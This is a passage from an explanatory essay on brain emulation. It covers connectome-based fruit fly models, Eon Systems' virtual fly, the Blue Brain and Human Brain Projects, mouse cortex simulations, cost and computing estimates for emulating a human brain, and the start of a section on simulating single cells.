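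The most impressive prediction concerned taste neurons named Ir94e, after one of their receptors. Other researchers had suggested that they draw flies towards mildly salty food. Before anyone had measured their effect on feeding, the model predicted that they suppress it, but more weakly than bitter-sensing neurons do, so that a strong enough sugar signal could overcome the suppression. Shiu and colleagues then activated both kinds of neuron in living flies while offering them sugar water. Activating either kind reduced feeding on a weak solution. On a solution 20 times stronger, only the bitter neurons stopped the flies from feeding.

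The results for water were similar. The model predicted that six types of neuron were necessary for flies to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of them reduced this response. It also predicted that five other water-responsive types were unnecessary, and was right about four. More than half of the neurons that responded to water in the model also responded to sugar, which suggested that the two pathways might support each other. When the team silenced the sugar-sensing neurons in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to water.

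### Predictions about grooming

Shiu and colleagues had set W using a feeding neuron, so they also tested the model on a circuit not involved in feeding. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons at the base of the antenna detect a touch or vibration. Earlier work had identified a short chain of neurons that carries this signal to two types of descending neuron, which send commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

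The researchers stimulated 147 of the sensory neurons in the model and looked for cells that could drive the descending neurons or whose loss would weaken the descending neurons' response. They found only a handful among more than 127,000 neurons, and these included members of every type in the known chain.

One prediction could not have come from the connectome alone. Two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the first cell in the chain, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Based on these counts, both groups should excite the cell. In the model, only the first group did so strongly, and calcium imaging in living flies gave the same result. A possible explanation from the model is that the second group also excites three other neurons that appear to inhibit the same cell. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the model, the second group could drive the cell,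 but nobody has yet tried this in a fly.

### What the 91 per cent measures

Shiu and colleagues could compare 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. Nearly all of these predictions were qualitative, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether flies still feed when it is silenced. People often quote the figure as the model's accuracy, but it does not mean that the model reproduces 91 per cent of a fly's brain activity or behaviour.

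The 106 cell types in the feeding screen make up most of the total. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95 per cent. But only 14 of the 106 types made the proboscis lift, so someone who predicted "no response" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's achievement was to find ten of those 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues give a separate figure of 84 per cent for the remaining predictions. That figure is the better summary, although some of those results were known in advance and all concern two well-studied circuits.

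Several of the failures have identifiable causes. One type of neuron, Phantom, triggers feeding in flies but does nothing in the model. It seems to work by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which releases a third cell to fire. Every neuron in the model starts out silent, so inhibiting one changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, needs an enzyme that cells use to make neuropeptides, and flies without the enzyme in those neurons behaved as if the neurons were silent. The model leaves out neuropeptides, gap junctions and internal states such as hunger.

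Wiring alone predicted responses very poorly in the worm, but the contrast with the fly is smaller than it looks. The Princeton team tried to predict the size of every measured response, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether strong stimulation would travel along short, known pathways. Shiu and colleagues do not expect their model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they cite the worm atlas as an indication of where their approach would fail. Some of the difference may also be biological, since spikes are common in the fly and rare in the worm.

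Even so, the fly model predicted a good deal about feeding and antennal grooming from a wiring diagram with crude signs, uniform neurons and no chemistry. This answers a common sceptical argument, since one could reasonably have expected such a model to predict almost nothing about behaviour. Other groups have since found the model useful for new questions. Shiu and colleagues mention a study by Sapkal and colleagues, who stimulated sugar and walking neurons together in the model and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking.

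### Letting a task supply the missing numbers

Real neurons are not identical, and measuring each one would take a very long time. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to find the missing values by training a model of the circuits that detect movement. These circuits repeat in a regular pattern behind the facets of the fly's eye. The model is a network of 64 types of neuron, connected as in the connectome.

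The regular pattern keeps the number of unknowns small. All neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse, so a network of tens of thousands of neurons has only 734 values to find. The researchers used standard deep learning methods to adjust these values until the network could estimate the movement in video clips. Although they never fitted the network to recordings of neurons, the activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including measurements of which cells respond to light or dark and which prefer a particular direction of movement.

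Unlike the units in the digital twin of the mouse, each unit in this network stands for a cell of a known type in a known place and influences other units along real connections. A researcher can therefore silence one cell type in the model, see what happens to the others, and then repeat the experiment in a fly.

The method also borrows from the theory route, because the researchers had to know what the circuit is for. Decades of work had shown that these neurons detect movement, so movement was an obvious task to train on. For most of the brain, nobody knows which task to use, and a circuit with several functions might need several tasks at once. A network trained on the wrong task could perform it well while its cells behave unlike the real ones. The method also works best where connections are sparse, since each missing connection removes an unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues note that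 synapses join only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of neurons in the fly's brain.

Shiu's model covers nearly the whole brain but treats its cells as interchangeable, while Lappalainen's gives each cell type its own properties but covers only one system. Combining them would require finding a training signal for all the circuits that do not process movement.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

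Neither model has a body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Eon presented it as a whole-brain emulation that controls a body and produces several behaviours.

The brain, a version of Shiu's model, came from the connectome. The body was NeuroMechFly, a detailed mechanical model of a fly that other researchers had developed separately. It had its own controller, so it could already move without a brain. Schons wrote in October 2025 that its walking, grooming and visually guided flight came from "a blend of bio-inspired control methods", and that its developers planned to connect it to neurons eventually.

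A few output neurons connected the simulated brain to the virtual body. They included descending neurons that make a real fly steer, walk forwards or groom, as well as MN9, which is involved in feeding. Eon's software converted their activity into commands for the body. When the virtual fly turned, the simulated brain supplied at most the signal to turn. The controller coordinated the six legs and kept the fly from falling over, which in a real fly is largely the job of the ventral nerve cord.

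Some arrangement of this kind was unavoidable, because FlyWire stops at the neck and nobody could trace the signals any further. But viewers judge such a video mainly by how natural the movement looks, and that depends on the controller. The choice of output neurons also accounts for some of the behavior. Biologists already knew that certain neurons make a fly groom, so if those neurons are wired to a grooming command, the virtual fly will groom whenever they fire. The connectome then only has to explain why they fire at the right moment. Shiu and colleagues had tested this for antennal grooming and feeding in 2024, and the video added little to that evidence.

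One test of how much the brain contributes would be to shuffle its connection weights, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, while leaving the body and the output neurons unchanged. If the fly still reached its food and cleaned itself at sensible times, the wiring would not be producing the behaviour.

### The male connectome and the September demonstrations

In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with computing help from Google, released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Roughly 33,000 of them are in the ventral nerve cord, the part previously missing from the map. Modellers can now trace commands from the brain through the cord to the motor neurons of the legs and wings, and signals from the body back to the brain. In principle, this makes a ready-made walking controller unnecessary.

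Within days of the release, amateurs had posted videos of a simulated fly brain playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running the shooter Doom, moving around in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault examined the ones whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber program's developer said it had overtrained on one piece of music and failed on others, and it made little use of what the fly supposedly saw.

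Other programs put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own weights. Mineault finds these entertaining but thinks the connectome is irrelevant in them, for much the same reason that we would learn little about the worm from a robot controlled through BAAIWorm's network. He says that "we have not uploaded flies" and that a working loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

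His objection applies to Eon's fly only in part. Shiu's brain model has no trained weights, and experimenters have checked some of its responses in real flies, so it is a better starting point than a network trained to play one song. But in both cases, a component not derived from the connectome produces much of what the viewer sees. The male connectome could let Eon and others remove that component. Removing it will make the problem harder, because the simple rules that worked for two short reflexes will have to produce well-timed rhythms in six legs, and Shiu and colleagues warn that their model may get precise dynamics wrong.

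### Does any of these count as an emulation?

Zanichelli and colleagues proposed their "minimal brain emulation" to settle questions of this kind. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), says such a model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include diverse cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. Plasticity and neuromodulation are among the report's scales, but the summary does not list them as minimum requirements.

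| Requirement | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximately all neurons** | Probably: 127,400 of an estimated 130,000 to 140,000 in the brain | No: movement-detecting circuits only |
| **Accurate synaptic connectome** | Yes, though without gap junctions | Partly: a local wiring pattern, repeated across the eye |
| **Diversity of cell types** | Barely: excitatory or inhibitory, otherwise identical | Yes: 64 types with their own fitted values |
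| **At least point neurons** | Yes | Doubtful: single-point cells with continuous voltages and no spikes |
| **Timescale of spikes** | Yes, although nobody has shown that the timing is right | No spikes to time |

The entry in the first row depends on how "whole brain" is defined. Shiu's model includes between 91 and 98 per cent of the brain's neurons, depending on the estimate of the total. That passes the full report's threshold of 90 per cent, but may not pass the online summary's, which is 95 per cent of both neurons and volume.

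Shiu's model falls short most clearly on cell types. It distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons, which the report's scale labels "most basic cell types", one step above having none. On a strict reading, the model therefore falls just short of the minimum. Lappalainen's model does much better on cell types but fails on coverage. The requirement about spikes is a little unfair to it, because many neurons in the early stages of a fly's visual system signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

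Eon's fly scores the same as Shiu's model because it uses the same brain and the minimum doesn't require a body. Eon has a stake in how such minimums are set, and the report discloses that Shiu, one of its authors, owns shares in the company. There is no sign that the criteria favour his model, which falls slightly short of the minimum.

Schons also describes a higher standard, a "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds a virtual body, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in a living brain. Shiu's model meets the requirement for a wiring diagram and perhaps the one for timing. Schons thinks no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically.

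Of the items on the longer list, changing connections matter most for AGI. A real fly can learn that a smell comes before an electric shock, and a male can learn from a female's rejection. None of the synapses in Shiu's model ever changes, so the thousandth taste of sugar has the same effect as the first. This may matter less for a fly than for a mammal. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas learning determines much of what a mammal's cortex does. A modeller can therefore probably learn more from a fly's wiring diagram than from a mouse's or a person's.

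## The Blue Brain Project and the step to a human brain

In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) known for his experiments on synapses, founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate mammalian cortex cell by cell. Unlike the fruit fly models, the project began without a finished wiring diagram. Nobody could map the wiring of a mammal's cortex at the time, and nobody has yet mapped all of it. IBM joined the project to show what its Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could do. In a 2009 lecture Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years.

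### A piece of rat cortex

The project's best-known result is a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the area that receives touch signals from the hind limbs. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes this block, which has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The researchers chose this tissue because neuroscientists had already measured a lot of it and could check new predictions about it fairly easily.

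The team started with the shapes of the cells. They recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They sorted the cells into 55 types by layer and shape, repaired incomplete branches, and made copies with small random variations. Then they filled the digital block with these copies, matching the usual density of each type in each layer.

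Next came electrical behaviour. Cells of the same shape can fire in different patterns, and classifying by both shape and pattern gave 207 types. Each neuron is a compartment model, in which the voltage Vₖ of compartment *k* changes according to an equation of the form

C dVₖ/dt = Σ g_c (E_c − Vₖ) + Σ (Vⱼ − Vₖ)/Rⱼₖ + Iₖ

C is the compartment's capacity to store charge. The first sum is the current through its ion channels. Each kind of channel *c* pulls the voltage towards its own level E_c, with a strength g_c that changes with the voltage. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments *j* through the resistance Rⱼₖ, and Iₖ is the input from synapses. A Blue Brain neuron has hundreds of compartments, whereas each neuron in Shiu's fly model has only one voltage.

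The team used rules to derive the wiring. The software first listed every place in the block where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. Real neurons form synapses at only some of these places, so the software deleted candidates until the rest matched measurements of how many synapses one neuron usually forms on another and how densely boutons, the swellings that release transmitter, occur along an axon. This left about 8 million connected pairs of neurons, less than 1 per cent of all possible pairs, with four or five synapses each.

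This procedure is partly random, so it gives a different diagram each time. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, a later study of the model, compares seven of these diagrams. The team also filled smaller gaps, for example by using tracings of a rare cell type from the next layer when they had none from the layer they were modeling.

Markram and colleagues report that the simulated tissue reproduced a range of earlier experiments, on slices and on living animals, without parameters being tuned to fit those results. They also found that its neurons can fire together or independently, with a sharp transition between the two states, and that physiological mechanisms can move the circuit from one state to the other. They suggest that cortex may use such shifts to process information in different ways. Nobody programmed the transition into the model, and detailed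 simulation is meant to produce results of this kind. But the transition is only modest evidence for the biological details, because much simpler networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons have similar transitions.

### Seung's objection

In 2009 Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher with a competing project, announced a simulation of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, calling the claim a scam. He argued that Modha's model neurons were much too simple.

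Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who advocates mapping connectomes, thought this complaint cast doubt on Markram's own work. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, he wrote that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say that they resemble a brain. He called the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success a potentially fatal flaw. A Turing test for simulated animals would identify a finished brain, but it would not help a team with only a fragment of cortex judge whether it is making progress.

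Seung also objected to the wiring. He understood Blue Brain to be following Peters' rule, under which contacts between axons and dendrites are accidental and each has a fixed probability of becoming a synapse. Neuroscientists had already found violations of the rule, and he expected many more. He credited Markram with making the model neurons realistic, but thought the simulation would still be wrong if the wiring was wrong. He accepted that the project could add real connectomes later.

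The 2015 paper is the closest thing to a reply. Markram and colleagues checked the finished model against many experimental datasets that they had not used to build it. A model of a fragment of the brain can be judged this way, by how many of the withheld facts about the tissue it gets right. They also argued against waiting for complete maps. It is debatable, they wrote, whether experimental mapping alone can supply enough data, and a modeller can predict many unmeasured values because facts about a circuit constrain each other.

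The reply answers part of the objection, since tests on withheld data can show whether the model has the physiology of rat cortex. They can't show whether it does what cortex does, because nobody gave the circuit a task. The results also leave the mechanism uncertain, because different settings might have fitted about as well, as with the worm models. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who objected that the method aims for a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" instead of one that somebody has mapped.

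Later evidence favours Seung on the wiring. A rule based on shapes and densities cannot produce the like-to-like pattern that the MICrONS data show among cells within an axon's reach. This may matter little in a study of cortical rhythms, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants intelligence from a simulation, because a statistical rule averages away whatever an animal has learned and stored in its particular connections.

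### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's much larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission threatening to boycott the project. They thought it was too narrow and premature, and that its leaders had too much control over the money. They were particularly angry that the leaders had dropped research on cognition from the core programme.

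A mediation committee upheld much of the criticism in 2015. Markram lost his leading role, and the project focused on brain atlases, databases and software for other scientists. It ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain, but it left an online research platform called EBRAINS.

Blue Brain had separate Swiss funding and continued until the end of 2024. Two papers that came out after it closed describe its most advanced cortex model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) covers the anatomy, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers the physiology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. That is about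 135 times as many neurons as in 2015, enough to include connections between neighbouring areas as well as local ones.

The team recreated five laboratory experiments with the model. They used two to calibrate it and extended the other three beyond the original work. When they injected simulated current into the cells that relay whisker signals, the model produced activity like that of living rats, to the millisecond. Switching off chosen model neurons had effects like those of switching off real neurons with light.

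But the larger model needed more guesses. The team still inferred the wiring from overlapping branches and replaced the missing input from the rest of the brain with random noise. They used mouse data for rats, adult data for young animals, and measurements from the hind-limb and whisker areas for the whole region. Whisker signals mainly reach a part of the cortex the model was not meant to represent. Each substitution is reasonable by itself, but together they make it hard to tell what a successful test confirms.

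The two projects ended for different reasons. The dispute over the Human Brain Project was largely about priorities and control, and the Commission never tested whether cell-level simulation works. Blue Brain showed that a large team can build and run detailed models of millions of neurons. After nearly twenty years, it had modeled about 1/20,000 of the number of neurons in a human brain, and its models had not controlled the behavior of a simulated animal.

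### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The Allen Institute took a similar approach to mouse cortex but relied more on data from the circuit it was modelling. Its 2020 model of the primary visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a central column and 179,000 point neurons around it, which prevent the column's edge from behaving unnaturally. The modellers adjusted the connections layer by layer until the firing matched electrode recordings from mice. They can show the model any film because a simulated thalamus turns it into spikes.

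Zanichelli and colleagues report that the modellers made several predictions about how visual cortex is wired by changing the circuit and comparing the results with recordings, and that independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions. They also report that in 2023, researchers compared the model with measurements of electrical currents across the layers and found that it did not match. The researchers had to change the connection weights and add feedback from other areas. The model had produced roughly the right firing with partly the wrong currents, the risk that critics of Blue Brain had described.

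In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe. The model has about 9 million neurons, each divided into several compartments, and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions. Simulating one second of brain activity took 32 seconds. The model has twice as many neurons as Blue Brain's largest cortex model, which covered only one region.

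Since nobody has a synapse-level map of the mouse cortex, the team had to wire most of the model from averages. The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, while the MICrONS volume has at least 4,400. The run is good evidence that computers can simulate a detailed mammalian cortex at a usable speed, but only weak evidence that this network works like a mouse's.

### Mapping a human brain

The first human connectome would be far more expensive than any map so far. Recent larval zebrafish projects have cost about $100 a neuron, including preparation, imaging, tracing and proofreading. At that price, a human brain would cost

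86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

Today's real price would probably be higher, because human neurons are much larger than fish neurons and have more branches to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the local axon of one mouse pyramidal neuron, among the hardest cells to trace, takes about 40 hours and costs at least $400. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading in rodents. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 trillion. But about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that may be much cheaper to trace.

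However, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold in four decades, from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome. PATHFINDER, a Google tool that learns what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins, reportedly lets one person proofread 84 times as much tissue, although only on high-quality images. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can identify a cell by its colour after a break in the tracing.

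Schons expects that such methods will bring the cost of a first mouse connectome down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons multiplies his mouse figure by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human connectome, or a little over a dollar a neuron. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests tens of billions for the entire first human emulation, so he must expect prices to fall further. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent a neuron, 10,000 times lower than the zebrafish price.

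Images of a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would fill 2.4 zettabytes. This assumes the usual resolution, at which each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, is a cube 10 nanometres on a side and takes two bytes, so the brain contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for brains of different sizes, and they put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which could reduce the total to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes, an amount that the largest data centres could hold.

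With present electron microscopes, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 machines working in parallel. The largest sample of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy patient, less than a millionth of the brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and when the researchers released the data, they had proofread only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

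### Running a human brain

Computers are closer to the scale of a human brain than microscopes are. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs between 0.3 million and 4 million floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s), and between 15 and 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end is for point neurons and the high end for neurons with five compartments. Applying these figures to a human brain in real time gives

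86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

El Capitan, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, can do 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Judging by these specifications, it could run the simulation with capacity left over.

The calculation is less certain than it looks, because it gives a human neuron the same number of synapses as a mouse neuron. Synapses usually take up most of the work, as a simple formula shows:

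operations per second = N × (c + S × u × k)

Here N is the number of neurons, c is the work of updating one cell for a second, S is the number of synapses per neuron, u is how many times a second the computer updates each synapse, and k is the number of operations per update. Many programs update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, which makes u 10,000. *Event-driven* programs update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so at an average firing rate of about four spikes a second, u is about 4.

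If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and one update takes ten operations, the synapses alone need 10^19 FLOP/s if the program updates them constantly, and 4 × 10^15 if it is event-driven. In a footnote, Schons gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain, roughly 30 to 400 times the result from the per-neuron figures in the report he led. This is probably because the footnote seems to be based on constant updating and the per-neuron figures on event-driven synapses.

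Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole human brain. The best count for the neocortex is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, so the neocortex alone exceeds the lower estimate. That is about 10,000 synapses for each of its 16 billion neurons. But a study found that macaque cortical neurons receive two to five times fewer synapses than those of mice, so the correction could be upward or downward. At 1,000 trillion synapses, storing one four-byte number per synapse would take 4 petabytes, more than the entire estimate above.

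Memory also matters more than arithmetic because processors have become about three times faster every two years, while the speed at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. In a simulated brain, any neuron may have to signal to thousands of others on distant chips, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and would still run slowly. In May 2026, the Allen Institute compared the requirement to an entire data centre.

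### The unsettled level of detail

All of these figures depend on how much biology the model includes. The 2008 roadmap's estimates are much higher than the recent ones:

| What the model includes | FLOP/s for a human brain in real time |
|---|---|
| Point neurons, at the 2025 report's mouse figures | 3 × 10^16 |
| Five-compartment neurons, at the 2025 report's mouse figures | 3 × 10^17 |
| Spiking neurons (2008 roadmap) | 10^18 |
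| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells (2008 roadmap) | 10^22 |
| Electrical behaviour and metabolites (2008 roadmap) | 10^25 |

El Capitan is fast enough for the first three rows. It would need to be nearly 6,000 times faster for 10^22 and nearly 6 million times faster for 10^25.

The second and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 30,000, although both describe neurons with several compartments and realistic currents. Much of the difference comes from choices about how many compartments to use and how to update synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work suggesting that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how dendrites combine their inputs, but add that a highly detailed model might need hundreds.

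The Fugaku run allows a rough check against a real machine. Fugaku's tested speed is about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and it needed 32 seconds to simulate one second of mouse cortex. If the run used most of the machine, scaling up from 9 million neurons to 86 billion gives about 10^23 FLOP/s for a human brain in real time. The older figure of 500 core-hours for one second of about 40,000 detailed neurons also implies a very large requirement, roughly four trillion processor cores for a human brain. Both results measure machine capacity rather than useful operations performed, and better software could reduce them a great deal. But they suggest that the roadmap's 10^22 is a better guide for simulations with detailed neurons than the recent 3 × 10^17.

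The recent estimates also leave out neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes in synapses (plasticity). Zanichelli and colleagues say that the models whose resource needs they estimated could not form new memories. Such a model would not be an AGI, because it could not learn a job or remember yesterday's instructions. Adding plasticity means storing more numbers for each synapse and updating them as the model runs, so it would add most to what is already the largest resource need.

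Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments to find out how much detail a brain model needs, a question no one can settle by argument. They would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, then remove features from the models one at a time to see which ones matter. The results might not fully apply to humans, because a zebrafish larva could do without some mechanism that people need to remember a conversation for years.

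### Runs at human scale

Several teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, or nearly as many. The most ambitious attempt to link such a network to a real person came from Fudan University in Shanghai, whose Digital Twin Brain simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slower speed, simulating ten years of childhood would take more than a thousand years.

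The researchers took the layout from brain scans of a member of their team. One kind of scan gave the density of neurons in each three-millimetre-wide cube of brain, another gave the likelihood of a connection between any two cubes, and a third gave the share of connections that stay local. They then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled functional MRI recordings of a person looking at and judging pictures. After this fitting, the correlation between the simulated and recorded signals was 0.75 across the cortex. When they trained the model to predict how people would rate the emotional effect of pictures, its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings, which accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation.

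Neither result reveals much about the neurons. The scanner gives one number for each cube three millimetres wide, which holds about two million neurons on average, and many different wiring patterns inside the cube would produce the same number. Models like the Virtual Brain fit similar recordings with a few equations for each region, so the 86 billion simulated neurons may have contributed little to the match. The average simulated neuron also had about 550 synapses, perhaps five to ten times too few. CerebroSim has closer to the right number of synapses, but they were not measured either.

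The cerebellum is easier to model because its wiring is unusually regular. A Japanese team led by Tadashi Yamazaki simulated 68 billion cerebellar neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on the K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. They used measured cell densities and placed connections at random, with a probability that fell with distance. The model reproduced the activity behind one reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Its main output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 seen in animals. Comparing the model with a reflex is a better test than comparing it with brain scans, because the reflex is a known function of the circuit, but many different circuits would probably pass.

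An earlier model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman included every region of the human cortex, with simplified neurons of 22 types. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a review, reports that the model combined human fibre tracts with local circuits from the visual cortex of cats. It stayed active without input and produced alpha, beta and delta waves like those in human scalp recordings. It was extremely sensitive to its starting conditions. Lifelike rhythms are evidently easy to get from a network with roughly the right proportions of cells, so they are poor evidence that a simulation could think.

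These runs have shown that computers can store a network as large as the human brain's and pass spikes around it. None of the networks has held a conversation, solved a problem or learned a skill, and their builders did not expect them to. The builders mainly wanted to test machines and software, and invented synapses work as well as real ones for that purpose.

### Inferring function from structure

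The obvious remedy, recording from every neuron and fitting the model to the data, may never be possible in mammals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single active cells only within about 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the surface. The best recordings in mice cover about a million cortical neurons twice a second. To capture spikes across the whole mouse brain, researchers would have to record about 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which would produce 7,000 times as much data. A human brain would require more than 8 million times as much. Electrodes reach deeper than microscopes, but each one damages the tissue it passes through.

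The limits are even tighter in people. Researchers cannot ethically use calcium imaging in healthy people because it would require altering the genes of their neurons. During brain surgery, a single modern probe has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording every neuron in a human brain as permanently out of reach. That may be too strong, since they allow that swarms of microscopic wireless sensors might one day work in mice, but faster computers and better software will not overcome the opacity of brain tissue.

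A dead brain is much easier to work with. Researchers can slice it, label it and image it for years. The plan, which Haspel and colleagues would begin in the worm, is therefore to infer what each neuron does from its structure, in four steps:

1. In a worm, fish or fly, record the neurons and switch them on and off, then map the wiring and important molecules of the same animal.
2. Train a model to predict how each cell and synapse behaves from its size, shape and molecules.
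3. Test the predictions on cells and animals that the model has not seen.
4. Map a mammal's brain with the same molecular labels and use the model to fill in the missing values.

There is good evidence that anatomy can be used to estimate one property, the strength of a synapse. Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. A connectome that includes synapse sizes therefore provides some information about synaptic strength, which Blue Brain's rules could not provide.

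Most of the other values depend on molecules that an electron microscope doesn't show, such as receptors and ion channels. Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method planned for the worm, can help because fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue. Researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain this way. Schons warns that hundreds might be necessary, and he calls the whole approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

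Seung's argument about cell types gives some reason for optimism. In the worm, almost every neuron is its own type, so modellers may need separate measurements for each. A mammal has far fewer types than neurons. If cells of one type behave alike, researchers can measure a sample of each type in brain slices and apply the results to billions of others. Most of the information specific to one brain would then be in its wiring. The assumption is least safe for synapses, because learning changes them individually, even between cells of the same types.

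Moving from small animals to people is the weakest step in the plan. Many of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, and a rule that predicts their behaviour from their molecules may fail for cells that do. Researchers could test whether such a rule works on human tissue long before anyone maps a human brain. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy cortex to reach a tumour or the source of seizures, and slices of it stay alive long enough for patch-clamp recording. A team could record from these cells, map the same slice, and test how well a model trained on mice or fish predicts what human neurons do.

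## Simulating a cell, an embryo and a growing brain

Blue Brain, the fly models and the plan to infer a neuron's behaviour from its molecules all start from a brain that already exists. A modeller could instead start from a fertilised egg, simulate its divisions, and let a brain develop in the computer. The simulated neurons would wire themselves up, so nobody would have to scan a brain, and the modeller would not need to know why the result was intelligent. Much of the starting data is already available, since geneticists have sequenced the human genome.

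The modeller would still need a theory, but one of cells, good enough to compute which genes each cell switches on, how cells push, pull and signal to each other, and how axons find their targets. The newborn brain would then need a body, surroundings and years of experience, as well as the right rules for changing its synapses. Nobody has such a theory of cells for any animal, and the most complete simulations so far are of single bacteria.

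### Simulated bacteria

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford University published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, they chose it mainly because it has one of the smallest known genomes. They divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modelled each with whatever mathematics suited it. The processes run separately for one simulated second, update a shared record of the cell's contents, and start again.

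For metabolism, the team used flux balance analysis. If *v* is a list of reaction rates, and the table *S* gives how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses up, the basic method looks for rates that satisfy

S v = 0

and, among these, picks the ones that let the cell grow fastest. This saves measuring the speed of every reaction. In return, the modeller has to assume that no substance builds up and that the bacterium grows as fast as it can, which is a small theory of what metabolism is for.

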